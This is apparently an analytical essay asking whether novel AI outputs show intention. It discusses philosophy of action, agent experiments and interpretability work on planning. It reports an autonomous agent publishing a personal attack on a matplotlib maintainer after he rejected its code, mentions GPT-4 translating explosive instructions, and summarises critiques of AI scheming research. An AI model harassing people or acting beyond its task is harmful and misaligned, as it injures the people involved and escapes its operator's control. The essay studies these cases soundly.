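In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh rejected a code change that an agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library he helps maintain as a volunteer. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. Shambaugh investigates the case in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and quotes a statement from the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously.

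The operator described the agent as a social experiment. Its task was to find bugs in open-source scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to schedule its own checks for replies, to blog frequently and to document its dealings on GitHub, the website that hosts the projects. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

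The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information; everything else was "fair game", though the file did not mention attacking anyone.

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. One of the denials reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing. The operator says that after the agent reported negative reactions, the only guidance was "you should act more professional". The statement does not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

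If the operator is telling the truth, the rejection triggered the post, and the agent learned of the rejection through checks the operator had told it to set up. The aim of getting fixes accepted also came from the operator, but the agent made the striking choice to pursue it by publishing an attack. It is less clear whether the agent had also acquired an aim of its own, such as punishing Shambaugh. An agent with that aim should have kept pursuing it, but this one published an apology and attacked nobody else. The operator's remark about professionalism may have contributed to that.

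The personality file invited the agent to rewrite it, which makes it harder to tell who set the aim. The operator does not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared or changed. If the operator wrote them, the attack looks like a foreseeable result of careless instructions. If the agent added them in earlier sessions, its own output helped drive the attack. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

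Little of this can be checked, because the operator is anonymous, could have invented the file, and released no logs. The only record of the agent's activity is what it did on GitHub. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it. For the last possibility, he cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University, Li's institution, that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook's activity. But Li's 54.8 percent is a share of classifiable agents, not of activity, and irregular timing does not mean that a person wrote the posts.

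Much of Shambaugh's evidence that the agent acted autonomously is about who wrote the text. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break, did its research faster than a person could, and got obvious facts wrong. Its posts used straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement used curly ones. This makes a human author unlikely, but we would see the same evidence if the operator had typed "write something about this guy" and left the rest to the agent. The stronger evidence against such an instruction is circumstantial. The agent wrote on GitHub that it received corrective guidance only afterwards, and the apology does not fit an operator who wanted to provoke people. Whether the operator is liable is a separate question that does not depend entirely on who had the idea.

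### Agents without a task

An agent with no task should be a better test, since nobody has given it an aim to pursue. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models "You have no external task and can do what you want" and ran each one three times, for ten cycles per run. At the end of every cycle, the program restarted the model with its previous messages and a memory it could write to. The agents could also message a human operator, who replied but never wrote first.

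Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves projects and carried them out. Others ran experiments on their own thinking, and the rest philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on themselves | Philosophy about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
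| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 began by reading about ant colonies. Some search algorithms imitate how ants follow scent trails. In the third to fifth cycles, the agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It then wrote out the algorithm, analysed a small example mathematically, planned an experiment and wrote the code. It couldn't run the code, so it traced the steps in text and found four errors. The prompt had not mentioned ants, algorithms or experiments, and the project stayed coherent for most of the run.

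This comes closer to initiative about aims than anything on Moltbook, but the agents had more direction than "no task" suggests. The rest of the prompt described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to "proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing would have disobeyed. The operator's replies could also steer a run. When Google's Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the point was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate what interests it. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

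In a small test during the same run, the Gemini agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes. It wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to read them. The agent's behaviour shows that the prediction failed, but the explanation came afterwards, from a model trained on human descriptions of such feelings. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and the models' design rather than self-awareness.

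The patterns still help explain the email to Shevlin. All six runs with Claude models turned to the agent's own mind or nature. Alexander Yue's agent also ran on a Claude model, and he had told it to do what it wanted. Its interest in papers on AI consciousness astonished people, but someone who had read Szeider's results might have predicted it. As with the neighbour who clears the snow, being predictable doesn't rule out initiative, but it does mean that people's surprise was no evidence of initiative.

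Szeider's experiment did little to test persistence, because nothing got in the agents' way. A harder test would be to interrupt a project halfway, for instance by deleting some of the agent's notes or offering it an easier topic, and check whether it returned to its original aim. Repeating the runs without the prompt's words about exploration would show how much of the activity depended on them.

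### Who chose the problem

The mathematical results of 2026 surprised far more people than any agent's email. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) records in unusual detail what the model had been told before producing one of them. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, the points where this function equals zero, apart from those not relevant to the primes, all lie on a single line.

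Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two copies developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried and failed to find new ones, and most of the others checked the arguments. They did not prove the hypothesis, but Claude combined recent work by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000 to prove that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line. The previous record was 41.6 percent.

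Sumner started the work and set its aim, and Claude made the mathematical choices. Claude's persistence came partly from Sumner. Most of his messages were variations on "keep going" or "believe in yourself", and Anthropic thinks they helped the model get past its initial scepticism. Without those messages, Claude might have stopped after the first 650 ideas.

Sumner had not asked for a better lower bound, and Anthropic calls the result an "unintended byproduct". The model may have shown some initiative about aims here, because it turned from a request it could not fulfil to a result it could reach. It also volunteered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. But mathematicians had been raising this bound for decades as a form of partial progress, so the new aim was close to the old one, and the model went less far beyond its instructions than the nurse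 who phoned the pharmacy.

Mathematicians had also posed the other famous problems long before. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Anthropic notes that the prompt contained similar encouragement. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he announced in November came out of months of joint work with Claude, which had produced more than 250,000 pages. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes him saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which is about who did more of the work towards the end, not who chose the problem.

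The case where it is most tempting to see initiative is a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic released on 2 December with the signature "Claude, Anthropic". A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every such operator maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space that quantum mechanics uses, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. Claude's paper constructs a bounded operator that has no such subspace.

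*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) traces work on the problem back to 1954, when Aronszajn and Smith proved that every operator in one important class has an invariant subspace. In the 1980s Enflo and Read found counterexamples in the broader family of Banach spaces, which left Hilbert spaces as the main open case. The problem was therefore already well known and recognized as important.

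An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, while already working on the proof, the model had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related but easier problem. OpenAI's construction keeps its building blocks apart, whereas Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances. The model thus kept the same aim after reading OpenAI's result and changed its method to use what it had read, which is good evidence of persistence. This does not show whether the model kept going by itself or whether a program or person kept restarting it.

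Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reran the formal version through three separate proof checkers, and all three accepted it. These checks establish that the theorem is true. The signature credits the model with the proof but doesn't show who chose the problem. To learn that, a reader would need the instructions that started the work, like those Anthropic published for the zeta function.

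In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes leaving more of the choice to Claude by letting it look for problems that suited its abilities. This led him to build BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for similar calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

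## What intention is, and whether new outputs are evidence of it

An AI system could start something without intending to, just as a woman may start humming in a silent library without being asked and without meaning to. Philosophers disagree about what intending requires, and a machine would have to meet quite different conditions under each of their main accounts.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

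The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1957 that intention appears in three forms. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) illustrates them with a doctoral student who intends to finish a thesis by the end of the year, types words in order to finish it, and works on it intentionally. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if we can ask the person "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason, not just a cause. Someone who replies "I didn't realise I was" rejects the question, but someone who replies "No particular reason" accepts it, so even a pointless action can be intentional.

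Anscombe also noticed that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. If a man saws a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, he intentionally saws a plank but does not intentionally saw Smith's plank, although there is only one action.

This is a problem for the inference from novelty to intention, because the description that makes an output surprising is often not one under which anyone could have intended it. Alexander Yue's agent sent an email, asked a philosopher about his work and astonished him. Even if it did the first two things intentionally, it need not have meant to astonish anyone. AlphaGo's Move 37 improved the program's chances of winning and upset experts' assumptions about strategy, but the search that selected it evaluated moves only by how likely they were to lead to a win.

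Language models can always answer the question "Why?", so their answers are weak evidence of intention. Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. An agent that reads yesterday's log to find out why it sent an email is relying on observation. An agent that writes what it is about to do and then does it is a better candidate for this kind of knowledge, provided that such statements are reliable. In Szeider's experiment, the Gemini agent predicted that it would message the operator, but it read its notes instead.

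### Davidson's reasons as causes

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason for which someone acts is also a cause of the action. Suppose a woman phones her mother. She wants to hear about a hospital appointment and to borrow the car. Either would be a good reason to call, but perhaps she called only because of the appointment. Davidson thought that acting on a reason differs from merely having it because the reason causes the action.

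By this standard, an AI system would need a state that represents an aim and information about how to achieve it, and both would have to cause the output. Keshet would add that the state must mean something to the system itself. An output that merely looks as if such a state had produced it would not be enough.

Davidson saw that the right cause is not enough to make an action intentional either. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would free him of it. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused what he wanted, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson doubted that anyone could say precisely what the right kind of chain is.

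Something similar could happen with a software agent told to get a busy programmer's attention and to keep its drafts private. Its notes about the programmer might grow so long that they push the privacy instruction out of the text the model receives. The agent might then publish an unfinished draft, which the programmer notices. The aim of getting attention would have caused the publication and been achieved by it, but the agent would not have published the draft in order to be noticed. Someone who knew only the aim and the result would probably get this wrong without tracing the steps between them.

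### Bratman's plans

The American philosopher Michael Bratman, whose main book on intention appeared in 1987, treats intentions chiefly as elements of plans. Suppose a woman decides in June to visit Lisbon in the second week of August. She does not decide again every morning, but she turns down a work trip that week and starts looking for flights. A mere desire to see Lisbon would not have these effects, because people can want many incompatible things at once. Computer scientists took up the idea, including Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who defined intention in terms of goals that persist.

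Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots make commitments of this kind. Developers' training scores attach to particular texts, not to messages the chatbot is supposed to convey, and the scoring might simply favour certain words. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it is P. A flattering chatbot replies "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. Its answer is correct either way, but its "yes" expresses no consistent message. OpenAI's accidental reward for goblins is a real example of scoring that favoured certain words.

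However, the way developers score a system does not settle what the trained system contains. Evolution favoured whatever helped people's ancestors reproduce, yet people form intentions about other things, such as visiting Lisbon. Agents that keep notes also do something like planning. OpenAI's o3 worked on its ant-inspired algorithm over several cycles, and the early steps determined what it did later. To test whether this was a plan in Bratman's sense, researchers could offer the agent a topic it usually chooses when starting afresh. If it accepted the topic at the start but turned it down halfway through the project, the project would be ruling out options as a plan does.

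Bratman's account also gives a reason to expect intention to make behaviour less surprising. People plan partly so that they can rely on each other, and a friend who knows about the Lisbon trip can predict much of what the woman will do in August. An agent's plan should therefore show up as a series of actions that become easier to predict once someone has identified the plan, so a single astonishing output provides very little evidence of a plan.

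### Interpretationism

Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, such an explanation is good, roughly, if it is simpler than the alternatives and makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is no simpler than citing gravity, and it predicts less. Saying that a man bought coffee because he wanted some is far simpler than describing his cells, and it predicts what he would have done in other circumstances, such as going to another café if the one he went to had been closed.

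This is the easiest account for an AI system to satisfy, since it sets no conditions on what the system is made of or whether it is conscious. But a first impression of intention isn't enough, because anyone can invent an intention to fit a single output after the fact. If a model writes "She opened the volcano", we could say that it wanted to be surreal, but this explains nothing unless it also predicts what the model will write next.

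Critics object that successful predictions are not enough to show intention. Freire and colleagues note that models' accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even consistent behaviour would not prove people right to see intentions in it, since better performance might only strengthen the illusion. An interpretationist would reply that a pattern which holds up under every test is not an illusion. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and argues that no behaviour, however capable, can show that a model has undertaken a commitment, because doing so requires a place in a practice where others can challenge and penalise you, and people give or withhold that place. This may be right about promises, but it is less convincing about intentions, because a burglar alone in a house intends to open the safe even if no one ever holds him to it.

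### A definition that can be calculated

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of intention that is precise enough to apply to software. It covers what Anscombe called the intention with which someone acts. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

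In general, an agent intended to cause an outcome *o* with an action *a* if some alternative action *a′* would have been at least as good for the agent, had *a′* been guaranteed to cause *o* too:

$$EU(a) \le EU(a' \text{ with } o \text{ guaranteed})$$

*EU* is expected utility, the average value of the results by the agent's own standards and beliefs. If several outcomes are needed together to make the alternative good enough, and no smaller set would be enough, the agent intended all of them.

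One of the paper's examples is Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If losing the garage costs Bob 4, the insurance pays 10, and he doesn't care about the car, the fire is worth 6 to him. If the insurance pays only 5, but he has a grudge against Alice and values destroying her car at 5, the fire is again worth 6. The table shows what leaving the garage alone would be worth to Bob if various outcomes were certain anyway.

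| Certain without a fire | Bob who doesn't care about the car | Bob with a grudge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance payment | 10 | 5 |
| Destroyed car | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The Bob who doesn't care about the car intended only to get the payment, since that alone raises the value of doing nothing above 6. The Bob with a grudge intended both outcomes, since only the two together are enough. An observer would have seen the same fire in either case.

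The calculation has no term for how new or how probable an outcome is. If the fire had burned in a colour nobody had ever seen, the colour would have been a side effect unless Bob cared about it. An unlikely outcome can still be intentional, as when someone buys a lottery ticket in order to win. Outcomes that would have happened anyway do not count as intentional. In another of the paper's examples, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random and sails into the mines, the spy did not intentionally cause that, even though the spy wanted it to happen.

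Researchers rarely know what an AI system values, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test of intention, which makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system changes what it does. They instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already suggested a banana, it just agreed. When the user suggested an apple, it approved and then hinted at something yellow that monkeys love. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". Steps towards a goal can also count as intended. When they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered towards "monkey" and moved on once the user had said it.

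These are single conversations, and a change of wording can alter a model's reply for reasons that have nothing to do with its aims. In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test gives the odd result that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. They compare the case to one in which a man driving to kill his uncle loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Alternatively, the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 weigh harmlessness more heavily than helpfulness.

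The behavioural test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat switches off the heating if the sun has already warmed the room, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their main definition only for systems that respond in the best possible way to every change. They think GPT-4 approximately does this. People who think more is required can treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for intention.

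Even so, the test could help with cases that surprise alone cannot settle. It was unclear whether the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh wanted to get its code accepted or to punish him. With the agent's files, researchers could run copies of it and have the project accept the code before the copies started writing any attack. If the copies no longer attacked him, getting the code accepted was probably the aim. If they still did, the attacks had some other cause.

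### Four combinations

An output can be new or routine, and either kind can be intended or unintended. All the machine examples in the table except the trousers rely on the behavioural test.

| | A person | A machine |
|---|---|---|
| New and intended | Writes her own wedding vows | GPT-4's riddle about a yellow fruit |
| New and accidental | Mistypes a word and coins another | An image generator's three-legged trousers |
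| Routine and intended | Locks the door every night | GPT-4 telling someone with chest pains to seek help |
| Routine and unintended | Snores every night | A game-playing program collecting a coin |

GPT-4 gave standard medical advice. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 stopped urging the user to call for help and answered the original question about taking aspirin, so it passed the test. The game-playing program learned to play a video game called CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and it collected the coin repeatedly. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still went on to the end of the level, because it had learned to reach the end rather than to collect the coin.

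Someone who doubts that GPT-4 intends anything can ignore the machine column, because the human examples are enough to show that neither property guarantees the other. But novelty could still be evidence of intention. Smoke without fire is possible, and smoke is still good evidence of fire. What matters is how much more often novelty occurs with an intention than without one. If *N* is the discovery that an output is new and *I* is the hypothesis that the system intended it, then

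$$\frac{P(I \mid N)}{P(\text{not } I \mid N)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(N \mid I)}{P(N \mid \text{not } I)}$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. For the exact wording of a 200-token email, it is very close to 1, because almost every such email is new whether or not anyone meant it. Its newness should therefore not change our opinion. Anyone who infers intention from novelty needs to identify a kind of novelty that would be much rarer without intention.

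### What a photocopier can do

Lederman and Mahowald look for such a case, and they begin by conceding the easy ones. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. New sentences seem to be a problem for it. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because the biographer was writing about him, even if the page blew into a faulty copier by accident, but a sentence that nobody has written before is not a copy of any original.

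Lederman and Mahowald answer that a sentence can inherit different parts of its meaning from different sources. They imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another chosen at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and probably new, but still meaningful. The new sentence's words get their meaning from earlier uses, and its structure comes from the original sentence.

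A program that printed single words at random might one day produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564." Each word would have its meaning, but in Lederman and Mahowald's view the whole would not be a sentence, because its structure arose by chance, like that of sand blown into the shape of a sentence. Language models are different because they produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. New text can therefore be meaningful without the model intending anything.

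In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) disputes the related assumption that a word's history generally fixes what it refers to. If Ostertag is right, a model's words need more than descent from human writing to refer to things. That would make their meaning harder to explain, but it would not make a new sentence evidence of an intention.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald then asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person and "refer to that person using an entirely different name you make up". GPT-4 had to state true facts about the person without ever revealing who it was. It chose the name "Marion Starlight" and wrote that Starlight was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction.

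The name "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. If so, it cannot have inherited that reference from earlier text, as a name in a photocopy does, because presumably nobody had ever called Robespierre that. Lederman and Mahowald did not search the training data, though they suggest that researchers could check such cases with models trained on known text. They also describe a stricter task, in which a model draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. No earlier text could refer to those parts, since they did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this but did not report testing it.

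One simple explanation for the new name is that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, just as a person playing the same game would. This hypothesis also predicts how GPT-4 would answer further questions about Starlight. For an interpretationist, having an intention just means that attributing it explains behavior simply and predicts it well, so the case is direct evidence that GPT-4 has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald add that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions. They don't think this makes models conscious or especially intelligent, and they believe rabbits and spiders have intentions too.

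The argument would fail if a person's intention gave the name its reference, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four people or groups who might have had that intention.

| Possible source | How it could give the name its reference | Lederman and Mahowald's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate answers in training | Their feedback ties the model's words to human goals | Models without such feedback could probably do the task too |
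| The model's creators | They intend its words to have their usual meanings, as a thermometer's makers do for every reading | The same model could have been built only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The person who wrote the prompt | She intends the name to refer to whoever the description fits | The name would still refer if a random process had happened to produce the prompt |
| The reader | She understands the name as Robespierre's | She could also understand words that the wind had written in sand |

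Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising of these, and admit that a better theory might distinguish a model's words from words formed by the wind. Their reply about the prompt shows at most that a name could refer without a prompter's intention, not that her intention played no part in the actual conversation. The prompter asked for a new name for a real person, which is most of what an intention to name Robespierre would contain. Lederman and Mahowald reasonably want one explanation that covers both situations, but their reply works only if we share their intuition about a prompt that nobody wrote.

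### Meaning without intention, or neither

Stone and Stojnić point out that three plausible claims cannot all be true: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires intentions to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Lederman and Mahowald doubt the third claim because they think the new name is some evidence that models have intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions at all, even in people.

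Stone and Stojnić's best evidence is slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false and loses the point. The word "rats" kept its ordinary meaning even though she didn't intend to use it. They think the meaning depends on which item a speaker's language system selected, and that language models select words in a comparable way.

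A slip involves an existing word, however, while the Starlight argument depends on a new one. To cover new words, Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who plays the same game. She has the politician Paul Barras in mind but gets her history wrong, and describes "Marion Starlight" in words that fit Robespierre. They hold that her text is about Robespierre despite her intention. This is much less clear. If the friend later revealed that she had meant Barras, most players would complain that her clues were wrong, which suggests that the name referred to Barras from the start.

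Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, keep the link between meaning and intention and draw the opposite conclusion to Lederman and Mahowald's. In one of their examples, Sita sees a baseball bat caught in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that she said something false, although everyone who heard her could have interpreted the sentence as true. Her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about. They argue that intention settles what words mean in general, because any string of letters could mean anything.

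For them, Sita has the required intention if a concept of the animal led her to use the word, even if she did not think about communicating. They deny that language models meet even this standard. They argue that a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. It learns only which tokens tend to follow which, and the same type of network could process proteins without any sign that its input was not language. Its choice of words is also partly random. When Sita hesitates between two wordings, both express what she believes, whereas a model may choose at random between tokens that lead to contradictory answers.

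The claim about "bat" is true only of the model's first step. In later steps, as Stone and Stojnić explain with the word "racket", the numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" gets different numbers from "racket" near "din" and "banging". The point about proteins would apply equally to brains, since nerve cells carry the same kind of pulse whether a signal began in the eye or the ear. The point about randomness is stronger, but the effect of randomness varies by question. Some questions get a different answer on every attempt, and others get the same answer in new words each time.

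If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody, and readers merely pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text and pick the interpretation that teaches them most. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare such text to an ant's trail in sand that happens to look like a sentence. They also reject the comparison with a photocopier. Suppose a community spoke a language with English grammar and completely different meanings, but its writing showed the same statistical patterns. A model trained on that writing would end up with the same parameters, so, they argue, it cannot be sensitive to meaning. This argument works only if every pattern stays the same. If only the word "bat" changed its meaning, to "spoon", it would start appearing in recipes, and a model would pick that up. The thought experiment shows that text never completely fixes its own interpretation, but models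 could still be sensitive to most of the differences in meaning that people write about.

### A name picked by dice

Lederman and Mahowald's argument combines two facts about "Marion Starlight": the name was new, and GPT-4 used it as if it stood for one particular person. We can separate these facts by using dice to choose the name. Suppose a model picks Robespierre, and a program then rolls dice to choose a first name and a surname from two long lists. The program passes the result, "Marion Starlight", to the model with an instruction to use it. The name is just as new, and no training text connects it with Robespierre, but the model had no part in choosing it.

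Suppose someone asks where Starlight was born, what profession he trained for and how he died, and the model answers that he was born in Arras, became a lawyer and was guillotined in 1794. The hypothesis that the model is using the name for Robespierre explains these answers equally well whether or not the model invented the name. If a model invented the name but placed Starlight's birth in Arras in one answer and in Corsica in the next, the name would be just as original, but there would be no consistent use for an intention to explain. The evidence of intention is therefore the consistent use of the name, and inventing it adds almost nothing.

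Novelty can remove a rival explanation, though it is not itself a sign of intention. If the model had written "Robespierre", its consistent answers could have come straight from the many texts that use that name. An unfamiliar name rules this out. Psychologists use made-up words in a similar way, to check whether a child has learned a rule of grammar or just memorised examples.

Other explanations are still possible. A short program could copy an encyclopedia entry on Robespierre, replace his name throughout with the one from the dice, and answer questions by looking up the answers in the altered entry. It would never contradict itself, but we can explain everything it does by describing the replacement, so even an interpretationist has no reason to credit it with an intention. A better test would be to ask questions that no entry answers, such as what Starlight might have thought of a law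 passed a century after his death.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 had chosen Robespierre when it introduced the name. The most famous pamphlet on behalf of the French commoners, a cause that GPT-4's text also mentions, was by Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. The description fits Robespierre best overall, but GPT-4 may have started without a particular person in mind, and each fact may have narrowed the possibilities for the next.

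Replays could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could stop the text just after the name first appears, let the model continue 100 times with different seeds, and count whom the continuations describe. If 95 of them fit Robespierre, something had already determined the person by then, and experiments on the model's internal states might find it. If the continuations were spread over Robespierre, Saint-Just, Danton and Marat, later random draws had determined the person, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about randomness would fully apply.

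To apply Ward and colleagues' test to the disguise, researchers could tell the model at the outset that the user already knows who Starlight is. If the model then wrote "Robespierre" instead of the false name, the false name's purpose was probably to keep the user guessing. That aim would still have come from the prompt, which asked for a disguise.

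## Experiments that look for intentions inside models

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, much like a human child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She seemed to have invented a name for it, as GPT-4 did decades later for Robespierre. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports like this persuaded many scientists that apes were close to mastering language, and why the excitement collapsed.

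"Water bird" would be impressive if Washoe had combined two signs to name the swan, but she may have signed about the water and then about the bird. We can't tell which from a single observation. It also matters what else she signed. Her 132 signs form 17,292 ordered pairs of different signs, so "water bird" in particular was very unlikely to appear by chance, but many other pairs would have impressed her observers just as much. If one random pair in 200 happened to suit the situation, 2,000 random pairs would include about ten apparent inventions. According to Summerfield and colleagues, researchers recorded the most impressive feats without considering how often chance would produce them.

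The psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Similarly, in the early 20th century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to his trainer's breathing. Terrace also asked whether Nim had simply learned that frantic signing brought treats sooner. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long. It began "give orange me give eat orange" and continued in much the same way.

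Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar faults in research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers do not want. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and then revealed that the developers had a conflicting one. That instruction may have prompted the behavior, much as Nim's trainers prompted his signs. Summerfield and his colleagues still think scheming may be a serious risk, so they ask for control conditions and clearer theories.

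The email from Alexander Yue's agent is an anecdote, like "water bird". But researchers who study language models have an advantage over the Gardners because they can run the same model thousands of times and change its internal states between runs.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts, such as rabbits or the colour green. Researchers can weaken a pattern, or add one taken from a different text, and see how the output changes.

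Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines whether the model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began. They had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, expecting it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

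The interventions also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Without the word "rabbit", the comparison to a starving animal disappeared and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The same change had no effect at any token other than the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line 70 percent of the time with the word the researchers had added. But the researchers found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

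This is much better evidence of intention than a surprising email. A state inside the model represents a word that is not yet in the text, shapes the wording that leads to it, and affects how the line ends. It therefore plays much of the causal role that Davidson gave to reasons. This evidence does not depend on the line being new or surprising. Someone who thinks, as Keshet does, that such a state must also mean something to the system will want more evidence than this.

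### How widely models plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model's representation of a future word as a plan only if it both causes the model to write that word later (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). In the paper's example, a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but this doesn't meet the second condition because the model would write "is" next in any case.

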